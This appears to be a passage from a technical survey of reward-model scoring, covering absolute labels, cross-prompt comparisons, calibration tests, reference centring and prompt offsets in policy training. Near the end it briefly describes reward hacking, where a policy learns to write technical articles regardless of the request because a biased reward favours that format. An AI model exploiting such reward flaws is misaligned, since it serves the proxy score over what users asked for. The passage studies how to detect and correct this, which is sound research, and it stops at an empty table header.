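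The main experiments use many absolute labels, although the paper calls the method data-efficient. The general training set has about 130,000 preference samples. GPT-4o graded the responses on several qualities, and the researchers averaged these grades and converted them to the three levels. For mathematics and coding, they checked answers against known solutions and changed the labels of wrong answers to bad. A separate role-play set has 31,000 examples labelled by six human experts, at least two of whom had to agree. The run with the lowest share of labelled data combined those 31,000 examples with an equal amount of general preference data without quality labels.

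Region flooding has mixed effects on benchmark accuracy. The table shows the results for models trained on the general data and the change from adding region flooding.

| Model size | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.3 (+1.2) | 62.4 (+1.1) | 86.2 (−1.6) | 70.1 (−1.4) |
| 14B | 63.4 (+0.4) | 65.6 (+1.3) | 87.3 (−2.0) | 72.8 (−1.0) |
| 32B | 64.6 (+0.7) | 67.3 (+1.2) | 88.9 (−2.4) | 74.8 (−0.8) |
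| 72B | 65.3 (+0.2) | 66.4 (+2.1) | 89.1 (−0.2) | 74.2 (+0.7) |

The quality labels were most reliable on tasks with checkable answers, which PPE Correctness uses. The researchers attribute the losses elsewhere to noise in GPT-4o's labels. The role-play results, which use expert labels, support this explanation. Region flooding raised the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3 to 65.4 when trained on role-play data alone, and from 68.1 to 70.2 in the mixed run. It also beat a Bradley–Terry model that used the quality labels only to weight each pair by the difference between its two responses' quality levels.

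Those measures all compare responses to the same prompt. Two smaller checks give evidence about absolute score levels. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly poor responses. The 32-billion-parameter model without region flooding generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below 5. Region flooding moved the good ones to between 7 and 9 and the poor ones to between 1 and 3. This shows that higher scores go with better responses, but such extreme cases are easy to tell apart, and they don't show whether a middling poem and a middling proof get the same score.

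The other check measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. With grades grouped into the three levels, region flooding cut the error on RewardBench from 10.62 to 5.18 percent. GPT-4o produced most of the training labels and helped verify the test labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match GPT-4o's quality labels.

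### Comparisons across prompts

A developer can also anchor prompts to each other without absolute labels, by asking judges to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. The loss for a cross-prompt pair is −log σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)), so adding different offsets to the two prompts' scores changes the loss.

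In the first section's example, same-prompt comparisons couldn't show whether prompt B's better answer scored 0.5 or 3.5. But a judge can compare that answer with prompt A's worse one, which scored 1.0. A score of 0.5 predicts that 38 percent of people will prefer B's answer, and a score of 3.5 predicts 92 percent. A modest number of such judgments would show which score is right.

Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparisons also give more accurate labels. They assume that annotators are more likely to pick the better response when the quality gap is larger. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt, because prompts add variation. In their worked example, doubling the variance of the quality gap raises the share of correct labels from about 67 to 73 percent.

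This benefit depends on how much quality varies between prompts. The variance doubles only if the between-prompt share is one half. If the share is 0.24, as in HelpSteer's ratings, the variance rises by about a third, and if it is 0.02, as in HelpSteer2's, it hardly rises.

Shen and colleagues show that a comparison gives less information when one response is much better than the other. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.018 when the scores are four points apart, or about a fourteenth as much. Their example is a world champion playing a beginner at chess, which reveals little about either player's ability. The most useful cross-prompt pairs therefore combine very different prompts with responses of similar predicted quality. They report that allowing cross-prompt comparisons made their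 selection of pairs significantly more efficient.

It's unclear whether people can make these judgments. The theory assumes that every response has a quality on one common scale, and that annotators can compare responses to different prompts as accurately as responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues' experiments couldn't test this because their labels came from a reward model, which has a single scale by construction.

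An annotator who has to choose between a decent sonnet and a decent tax explanation may have no settled basis for the choice. They might pick the answer that helps its user more, or the one that comes closer to the best possible answer to its prompt. Equal scores would mean different things under these two criteria, so the instructions would have to specify one. If annotators judge each response relative to what its prompt allows, cross-prompt comparisons will make the scores consistent, but the scores will measure how close each response comes to the best possible answer, not how much it helps the user.

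Comparisons also can't fully anchor the scores, even if they link every prompt to every other, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. This doesn't matter for pooled selection, which needs only the order of the scores, but a developer who wants a cut-off for acceptable responses still has to find out where on the scale it lies.

### Asking whether either response is acceptable

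Market researchers can find such a cut-off with anchored best–worst scaling. In ordinary best–worst scaling, a respondent sees four or five items, such as features of a phone plan, and picks the most and the least important. Over many sets, these choices rank the items finely, but they can't show whether even the top item matters to the respondent. The anchored method adds a question about this. In one form, respondents say after each set whether all, some or none of the items are important. In another, they answer yes or no for individual items.

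Analysts can treat the boundary between important and unimportant as one more item and fix its score at zero. Calling an item important then counts as preferring it to the boundary, and calling it unimportant counts as the reverse. Every item is compared with the boundary, so the boundary links sets of items that no respondent compared directly.

For reward modelling, a rater would compare two responses as usual and then say whether both, only the better one, or neither is acceptable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with score r beats an acceptability boundary fixed at zero with probability σ(r), the same probability used in the logistic loss on good/bad labels. Adding that loss to the comparison loss therefore gives an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with one extra competitor, the boundary, on every prompt. HelpSteer2-Preference already collected the "neither" answer through its "neither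 response is valid" option.

The extra question adds little work, because the rater has already read both responses. But it brings rater leniency back into the data. A lenient and a strict rater can agree on which of two responses is better, since each has to choose one, though the lenient rater will accept more responses. A mediocre response may also look acceptable beside a terrible one. And if raters accept both responses to most prompts, the labels show only that the responses are above the boundary, so the developer would need a stricter second question to separate them.

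### A zero that isn't tied to quality

Some training methods fix the zero point of reward scores without using any information about quality. Researchers proposed batch sum-to-zero regularization in May 2025 to stop reward models from giving extreme scores, which can mislead reinforcement learning. It adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, proportional to the square of the average score in each batch of training pairs.

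The penalty makes the scores average about zero, but it doesn't make zero correspond to any fixed level of quality. A batch in which prompt A's answers score 6 and 4 and prompt B's score −4 and −6 averages zero, and so does a batch with the two prompts' scores swapped. The average response in the training data would score about zero whether the responses were all excellent or all poor.

| What the developer adds to same-prompt comparisons | Fixes the levels of prompts relative to each other | Ties zero to a standard |
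|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across prompts | yes, if they link the prompts | no |
| "Would you accept either?" | yes, except where the answers are all alike | yes, the raters' idea of acceptable |
| A penalty on the batch average | no | no |

The penalty also tends to shrink the differences between prompts' average scores. If a batch contains n randomly chosen prompts, the expected square of its average score is the square of the overall average plus V/n, where V is the variance of the prompts' average scores. Once the overall average is zero, training can reduce the penalty further only by making V smaller. With 32 prompts in a batch the effect is weak, but it applies even when some prompts' responses really are better.

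## Testing whether scores mean the same across prompts

Ratings, good/bad labels and anchors can all give a reward model's scores an absolute level, but none of them guarantees that a score of 2.0 means the same thing on every prompt. Developers have to test this, and the most common tests cannot detect when the meaning changes between prompts.

### Tests that ignore prompt offsets

Within-prompt benchmarks such as RewardBench can't detect prompt offsets, and an invented example shows how much they can miss. The example has ten prompts with four responses each. Each of the five easy prompts has three good responses, and each of the five hard prompts has one. Model X gives every response to an easy prompt a 1 and every response to a hard prompt a 0. Model Y scores good responses one point above bad ones on every prompt, but adds 10 to all scores on the hard prompts. AUC is again the chance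 that a random good response outscores a random bad one.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt accuracy (a tie counts as half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Good responses when keeping the best of four for each prompt | 50% | 100% |
| AUC over the whole pool | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Good responses when keeping the top half of the pool | 75% | 25% |

A within-prompt benchmark would favour Y, which is perfect for best-of-four but worse than random selection for filtering a dataset.

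Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, include both best-of-n measures and AUC in a benchmark called PPE. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from one language model, on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and coding. For each K from 1 to 32, they drew K responses, took the one with the highest reward score and recorded how often it was correct. A success rate that falls as K grows means the reward model is giving its highest scores to wrong answers. This measure depends only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.

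PPE's AUC does not test whether scores are comparable across prompts. Before pooling, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores on each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which removes both the offset and the spread. Model Y's AUC would then be 1.0. They also drop most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the responses are correct, which are the prompts whose levels differ most. This is reasonable for their purpose of predicting how useful a reward model will be in RLHF, where offsets cancel in the ideal solution. But a high PPE score is no evidence that one threshold will work on every prompt.

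Calibration error can mislead in the same way. Peng and colleagues report an error of 2.76 percent for WildReward and 8.81 percent for the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM. They convert the score gap between two responses to a prompt into a probability that the model ranked them correctly, and compare that probability with how often it did. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gap, so a model whose scores can't be compared across prompts could do equally well.

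### What overall agreement measures

An AUC or a correlation over raw scores from many prompts depends on both the offsets and how well the model orders responses, and a single number doesn't separate the two. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much the two can differ. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Landesberg compared these grades, from 0 to 100, with reference scores released with the dataset, which served as proxies for true quality.

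Over all responses, the grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, and at 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21 percent of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have. Landesberg calls this measure recovery.

The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

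$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_R} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_S W_R}.$$

B and W are the fractions of variance between and within prompts, for the judge's scores (S) and the reference scores (R). Between-prompt variance was 74 percent of the total for the judge and 81 percent for the reference. With four responses per prompt, it would be about 25 percent by chance alone. The weight on within-prompt agreement is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22, and within-prompt agreement contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. The other 0.41 comes from the prompt averages, which have a correlation of about 0.53 between judge and reference.

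The same pattern held for five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Agreement on prompt averages doesn't help with best-of-four selection, but it may be most of what matters for filtering a dataset. The GPT-5 judge could therefore be a poor choice for selection and a decent one for filtering, though Landesberg tested it only for selection.

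The GPT-5 judge failed partly because of ties. It used only about 20 different grades, and 66.5 percent of same-prompt pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it which of two responses was better, recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. This change improved the order of responses but not the score levels.

Landesberg fitted one increasing function per judge to match its scores to the reference. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left recovery almost unchanged. Such a function barely changes the order of the scores, so pooled selection wouldn't improve much either. Correlation can therefore rise just because the scores have a more linear relationship with the reference, even if they are no more comparable across prompts.

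The choice of test responses also matters. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. The region-flooding check has the same weakness because it uses 100 clearly good and 100 clearly poor responses. A test pool should contain the kind of responses that the reward model will score in use.

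### The Poolwise protocol

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski test the selection decision itself. Their protocol, Poolwise, applies the selection test from their training experiments to any pool of responses whose quality labels come from a source other than the reward model.

The protocol then splits the shortfall from a perfect selection into two parts. Suppose the developer keeps three responses from a pool of two prompts with three responses each.

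| | Reward scores | Human ratings, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Prompt B | 3.0, 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 4, 0 |

The model keeps B's first two responses and A's first, which have an average rating of 3.0. The three highest-rated responses average 3.67. If the developer keeps the model's order within each prompt but chooses how many responses to keep from each, the best choice is three from A and none from B, which average 3.33. So 0.33 of the shortfall comes from keeping the wrong number of responses from each prompt, and subtracting 3 from all of B's scores would recover it. The other 0.33 comes from the model's order within B, where the response rated 1 scores above the one rated 4, and no prompt offset can fix that.

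The table shows the results on HelpSteer's validation prompts for the six released reward models from earlier sections, with 30 percent of the responses kept. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating of kept responses | Shortfall from sharing places | Shortfall from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
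| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 3.27 | 0.425 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 3.24 | 0.449 | 0.044 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 3.20 | 0.476 | 0.055 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 3.33 | 0.363 | 0.040 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 3.28 | 0.416 | 0.037 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | 0.386 | 0.035 |

The models trained on comparisons achieve 41 to 49 percent of the possible gain over random selection, and the models trained on ratings achieve 50 to 56 percent. (As noted earlier, the two groups also differ in training data.)

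About nine-tenths of every model's shortfall comes from dividing places badly among prompts. This overstates how much a model with better levels could gain, partly because the ratings contain errors that no model can predict. The best division can also avoid prompts that the model orders badly, so the shortfall from order is tiny even though the most accurate of these models order only about three in four pairs as the raters do.

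Judging reward models by pooled selection can also change which one a developer chooses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the prompts in half and chose the best of nine models on one half, either by within-prompt accuracy or by the quality of the selected responses. They then tested the chosen model's selections on the other half. Choosing by selection quality gained 0.04 points on average, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.079. The evidence is thin because the two rules picked different models on only one of the two halves. The gain disappeared when they dropped the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Those prompts can't show whether a model orders responses correctly, but a model that scores four poor responses too high will let all of them into the selected set.

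They also tested whether reward models could rank language models that had answered different prompts, which requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Five language models answered four sets of prompts: long ones, short ones and two groups of topics. In each of 20 trials, the researchers assigned each language model one set at random and ranked the five by average reward. They compared this ranking with the one the same reward model gave when every language model answered all the prompts. The two rankings matched in every trial for four of the twelve reward models and differed in 1 to 12 trials for the other eight. For the three reward models trained on ratings, they differed in 8, 11 and 12 trials, so training on ratings didn't prevent the differences. A difference isn't necessarily a scoring error, though, because one set of prompts can be harder than another.

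### How comparisons can teach levels

Reward models trained only on comparisons still do far better than chance at selecting among responses to different prompts, probably because a network uses the same weights on every prompt. Suppose it learns that a factual error lowers the score by two points and an unanswered part of the question lowers it by one. If both responses to a new prompt contain an error, both will score low, even though no training pair compared a response to that prompt with a response to another.

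Levels learned this way are right to the extent that prompts differ from each other in the same ways as responses to one prompt do. They can be wrong for anything that all responses to a prompt share, such as the prompt's topic or length, as in the earlier example of a feature marking legal questions.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that this indirect learning works fairly well. Across HelpSteer's prompts, the average score a reward model gave a prompt's four responses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating. Part of that correlation comes from agreement about those particular responses, so they also compared the average score of half of each prompt's responses with the average rating of the other half. The correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.31, but the correlation between the human ratings of the two halves was itself only 0.38. On HelpSteer2, the same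 test gave correlations near zero, but the correlation between the human ratings was −0.10, so the ratings showed no consistent differences between prompts for a model to match.

These levels seem to depend on the response and prompt together. When the researchers replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond", the correlation between average scores and average ratings dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15.

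### How much scores vary between prompts

A developer can also compare the between-prompt share of the scores with that of existing human ratings, which takes no new labels. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, the human share is −0.01, while the six reward models' shares are 0.34 to 0.64. On HelpSteer, the raters' share is 0.26, while all eighteen released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested have shares of 0.45 to 0.65. The shares for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, fall in much the same ranges as the reward models'.

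Most of this clustering remains without the prompt. When the fixed instruction replaced every HelpSteer2 prompt, the six models' shares were still 0.44 to 0.59. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic and style, so a model gives them similar scores even without seeing the prompt. Differences in length explain little of the clustering.

A share well above the raters' share is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that selection is bad, because the share depends on the scale a developer uses for the scores. Suppose prompt A's responses score 4 and 3 and prompt B's score 1 and 0, which gives a share of 0.89. Replacing each score s with 10^s gives 10,000 and 1,000 for A, and 10 and 1 for B. The order of the responses doesn't change, so neither does any pooled selection, but the share drops to 0.20.

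The share also doesn't show whether the levels are right. A model that scores easy prompts three points above hard ones has the same share as a model that scores them three points below. In the matched training experiment, the model trained on 1s and 0s had the lowest share on HelpSteer2 but selected poorly, while the correct-mean model, with a share of 0.33, selected best. On HelpSteer, where the selection took place, the correct-mean model had the share closest to the raters' (0.45), and the Bradley–Terry model had the highest (0.71). But among the nine released models in the test of model choice, the one with the lowest share and the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy each fell 0.04 to 0.09 points short of the best selector.

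Finally, the human share may be the wrong target. If side-by-side grading caused HelpSteer2's near-zero share, a reward model with a higher share could be closer to the truth.

### Longer prompts and wrong prompts

Comparing average scores between types of prompt can reveal more specific errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer2's 356 single-turn validation prompts at the median length. All 17 reward models and judges they checked gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts. The drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the interval excluded zero for 15 of the 17. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be chance. For 10 of the 17, the drop was reliably larger than the drop in human ratings.

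The median drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a developer who keeps the top 30 percent would keep about 35 percent of the responses to short prompts and 26 percent of the responses to long ones. If the human ratings are right, the filtered dataset would contain too few long prompts. But raters who lowered their expectations for demanding prompts could also have produced the difference. Scores on two splits by topic differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations, so topic, as the researchers grouped it, mattered less than length.

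Two more tests keep the response and change the prompt. In the first, the researchers scored each HelpSteer2 response under four other random prompts. The score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model, and between 88 and 99 percent of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. This confirms that the scores depend on whether a response fits its prompt. It doesn't show whether two responses that fit their own prompts equally well get the same score. The model with the largest drop also wasn't the best at pooled selection.

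The second test pairs every prompt with the same polite reply that answers nothing. The reply is about equally useless on nearly every prompt, so if scores are expected ratings, its score should hardly vary. The researchers measured how its score correlated with the scores of real responses across prompts. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.40 for the three models trained on comparisons, and 0.18, −0.01 and −0.30 for the models trained on ratings. The comparison-trained models' scores therefore seem to include a part that depends only on the prompt. The evidence is indirect, because such empty replies may be unlike anything in the models' training data.

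### Checking a reward model by type of prompt

A developer with a particular use in mind needs a more direct check, which is to find out how good responses with a given score really are on each type of prompt. The check has five steps:

1. Decide what an equal score should mean, such as an equal chance that a judge accepts the response.
2. Divide the prompts into types before looking at any results, for instance by topic, language, length and number of turns. Take the responses from the language models that the reward model will score in use.
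3. Collect labels for responses at every score level, with extra labels near any planned threshold.
4. For each type, group the responses by score and calculate the share of good labels in each group. Plotted against the score, these shares form a calibration curve.
5. Compare the curves. If scores mean the same on every type, the curves coincide.

The figures below are invented. They show the share of good responses at three scores.

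| Reward score | Arithmetic | Legal questions | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

A legal answer needs to score one point higher than an arithmetic answer to have the same chance of being good, so legal scores are offset by one point. Poem scores have a different spread, because two points on a poem are equivalent to one on an arithmetic answer. A threshold of 2 would accept arithmetic answers with at least an 88 percent chance of being good, but legal answers and poems with as little as a 73 percent chance.

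The test must compare the labels of responses that received the same score. Comparing the average scores of responses that raters judged equally good can make a sound model look faulty. For example, the earlier model that was often unsure about law gave correct legal answers lower scores than correct arithmetic answers, although its scores were accurate expected ratings.

The labels must also be comparable. If the legal raters are stricter than the others, the legal curve will be lower even if the reward model is right. Some raters should label enough responses of both types to link the two groups' ratings. Raters should see one response at a time, with prompts of different types in random order.

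The developer can also check for a habit that all the raters share by showing them pairs of responses that have the same reward score but answer different types of prompt, and asking which response helps its user more. If the scores are comparable, the raters should pick each type about half the time. Their answers may be noisy, like other comparisons across prompts.

The number of labels limits how narrow the types can be. A developer needs about 290 labels of each type near the threshold to tell an 80 percent chance of a good label from a 70 percent chance, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Ten types would take almost 3,000 labels. Errors can also cancel within a type. If the model scores long legal questions too low and short ones too high, the curve for all legal questions may look right.

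A useless model can also have matching calibration curves. If it gave every response the average rating for its type, it would be perfectly calibrated on each type but couldn't tell any two legal answers apart. The developer should therefore also measure within-prompt accuracy and run a pooled selection on the same labels, checking how many responses of each type the selection keeps.

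## Keeping or removing the prompt-level part of a score

A reward model's average score for the responses to one prompt depends on both how good those responses are and an offset for that prompt that is unrelated to quality. A developer can trust this prompt-level part of the scores, try to correct it, or subtract it and keep only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Trusting it has worked better for choosing data, whereas methods of training language models usually remove it.

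### Subtracting the level before selecting data

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested subtraction on pooled selection with a procedure they call reference centring. For each prompt, they sampled twelve new responses, six from each of two small language models, and scored them with the reward model. They subtracted the average of these scores from the score of every response being tested, which leaves the order of responses within each prompt unchanged.

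Centring scores on each prompt's reference responses can lead a developer to keep a poor response over a good one. Suppose an easy prompt has two good responses that score 3.0 and 2.8, and a hard prompt has two poor ones that score 1.0 and 0.2. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses keeps both good ones. If the reference responses average 2.9 on the easy prompt and 0.6 on the hard one, subtracting those averages gives the good responses 0.1 and −0.1 and the poor ones 0.4 and −0.4. The developer now keeps the poor response that originally scored 1.0 and drops the good one that scored 2.8.

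On HelpSteer's validation prompts, the researchers kept the top 454 of 1,512 responses, or 30 percent, before and after centring.

| Reward model | Kept responses that centring replaced | Average rating of the newcomers | Average rating of those they replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
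| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

The last column follows from the three before it. Responses that stay in the selection contribute the same before and after, so

$$\text{change in average} = \text{share replaced} \times (\text{newcomers' average} - \text{replaced responses' average}).$$

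For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Its newcomers were worse than randomly chosen responses, which average 2.83. Centring removed about three-quarters of the model's advantage over random selection.

The intervals for all six losses exclude zero, and the loss appeared at every selection rate from 10 to 70 percent. With centring, the third of prompts with the highest-rated responses lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places, depending on the model, and the third with the lowest-rated responses gained 28 to 91.

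Centring also cost WildReward, which learned from users' reactions, 0.165 points, while two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215. The three reward models trained on comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. Comparison-trained models had no target for the level of their scores, but the levels they picked up were still useful enough that removing them hurt performance.

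### Two other kinds of task

HelpSteer's ratings vary between prompts, so a method that discards this variation is at a disadvantage. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore repeated the test on two tasks with different measures of quality.

The first was RoSE, a collection of news summaries, from which they used 500 articles with eight summaries each. They measured how much of a reference summary's content each summary covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Centring lowered the coverage of the selected summaries for five of the six reward models, by 0.007 to 0.052, though the smallest of these drops could be due to chance. Coverage rose by 0.003 for ArmoRM, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015.

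The other was IFEval, the set of program-checked instructions, with six responses to each of its 541 prompts. Centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six responses passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so the order of the responses made no difference on half of the prompts. On those prompts, a developer can raise the pass rate only by selecting more responses from the prompts that the language models handled well, and centring removes the information needed to identify them.

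These results don't show that the levels are right. Subtracting the average score of the reference responses removes the prompt's offset, but it also removes the part of the score that reflects how well the reference models answer that prompt. A centred score therefore measures improvement over a small language model, much as KTO's implicit reward measures improvement over its reference model. None of the three tests measures whether such a score is useful in its own right.

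The loss also depended on the reference model. Six responses from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave a smaller loss than six from either of the original two. With DPA, the loss was 0.022, and its interval included zero.

### Correcting the level

A developer could subtract only part of the reference average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the fraction that worked best on half of the HelpSteer prompts and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case except one, where it was a tenth.

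They also fitted a formula that gives the two parts of the score separate weights:

$$\hat u = a + b_W\,(r - \mu) + b_B\,\mu.$$

Here r is the response's score, μ is the average score of the prompt's reference responses, and û is the predicted rating. Equal weights reproduce the ranking by raw score, and b_B = 0 reproduces full centring. On prompts held out from the fit, selecting responses by û instead of the raw score changed their average rating by only −0.011 to +0.018. If the levels were mostly arbitrary, the fit should have favoured a small b_B and selected better responses than the raw scores did. None of the other corrections tested, including one that predicted a separate adjustment from the text of the prompt, produced a clear gain.

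In the same experiment, for the two Skywork models, a predictor that used only prompt-level information selected responses rated 3.05 and 3.15 on average, compared with 2.94 and 2.95 for a predictor that used only centred scores. For the three models trained on ratings, the predictor that used centred scores did better.

These corrections use reference responses and about 190 labelled prompts. Their results provide little evidence about the larger remedy of training on ratings or anchors, which improved selection in the matched experiments described earlier.

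### Fixed cut-offs

Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool requires only the order of the scores, but a fixed cut-off also requires the scores to keep their meaning from one dataset to the next. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each reward model that kept 30 percent of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, and 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

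The sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, kept 32 to 33 percent. Its training data contained 94 of the 511 opening messages in HelpSteer2's validation conversations, so its stability may be partly due to this overlap.

A developer who planned storage or training time around a 30 percent selection would get up to twice as much data as expected. The average rating of the accepted responses was similar on the two datasets, at 3.17–3.38 on the original half of HelpSteer and 3.19–3.39 on HelpSteer2, but the share rated 0 or 1 rose from 0.4–3.1 percent on HelpSteer to 3.4–8.5 percent on HelpSteer2. Different raters graded the two datasets, so some of this change may come from the ratings. The safest practice is still to label a sample from each new dataset and reset the cut-off.

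### Whether better selection makes a better language model

In the preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool twice, once by raw score and once by centred score, keeping 30 percent each time. The two selections shared less than half of their responses. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each, using direct preference optimisation with 2,449 pairs.

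Training on the filtered data gave no measurable gain. Language models trained on raw-filtered or centred-filtered data won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the model they started from, as judged by a larger language model. The two trained models also performed about equally well in direct comparisons.

This is weak evidence that the filters are equally good. Training on either selection barely changed the language model's win rate, so a difference between the filters would have been hard to detect. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts, and the other on 8 to 12 percent.

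### What happens to the level in policy training

In reinforcement learning, the prompt is given, and the language model can only learn which of its possible responses to write more often. The prompt-level part of a score doesn't help with that choice. It can help someone filtering a dataset, who can drop every response to one prompt and keep more from another.

Most training methods therefore compare each score with a baseline for the same prompt. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the language model writes several responses to a prompt. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign* (2026) sets out, the advantage of response j is

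$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Adding an offset c to every score raises r_j and the mean by the same amount, so the offset cancels. Multiplying every score by a positive factor changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the prompt's spread cancels as well. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a paper on parallel reasoning, describes the resulting advantages as comparable across prompts. Their sizes are comparable, but equal advantages can reflect very different gaps in quality. Two responses that score 2.00 and 2.01 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 4, so a trivial difference on one prompt affects the language model's training as much as a large difference on another.

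*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two other methods, which treat the level differently. RLOO compares each response with the average of the other responses to the same prompt, which removes the offset but keeps the spread. REINFORCE++ uses one global baseline for all prompts, so all responses to a prompt with a high offset get positive advantages. The offset's effect on the updates cancels on average, because a language model can't make every response to a prompt more likely at once, but it adds noise in a single training step with a few sampled responses.

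### When the level attaches to a format

A per-prompt baseline removes an offset only if the offset is the same for every response to the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that in practice it often isn't. (They work mainly at Skywork AI and are a different group from the HelpSteer researchers.)

Suppose every request for a technical article in the training data is answered with a technical article, and every request for an advertisement with an advertisement. Since training doesn't constrain prompt offsets, the reward model may score all the articles five points higher. The network reads the prompt and the response together, and training doesn't determine whether the five points depend on the request or on the article format. During reinforcement learning, the language model may write a technical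 article in reply to a request for an advertisement. If the extra points depend on the format, the article scores higher than a proper advertisement. Both are responses to the same prompt, so the baseline doesn't remove the difference, and the language model learns to write articles whatever the user asks for.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). After their correction, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

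Their method adds a small layer that predicts the prompt's average score, C(x), from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, equal to the squared distance of each of the two scores from C(x). If m is the midpoint of the two scores and g is the gap between them, the penalty is

$$(r_c - C)^2 + (r_r - C)^2 = 2(m - C)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}g^2.$$

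The penalty pulls C(x) and the midpoint together and shrinks the gap. During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts C(x) from every score. This subtraction can't have reversed the ranking in the advertising example, because C(x) is the same for both responses. The reversal must come from training with the penalty, which may encourage the network to determine a prompt's level before processing the response.

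The researchers trained reward models in several ways and used each reward model to train the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2. One of the alternatives, ODIN, is an existing method that corrects for reward models' preference for long responses. The first column of figures shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs of chat responses, and the other columns show the language model's scores.

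| Training of the reward model | Accuracy on chat pairs | MMLU (knowledge) | DROP (reading) | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
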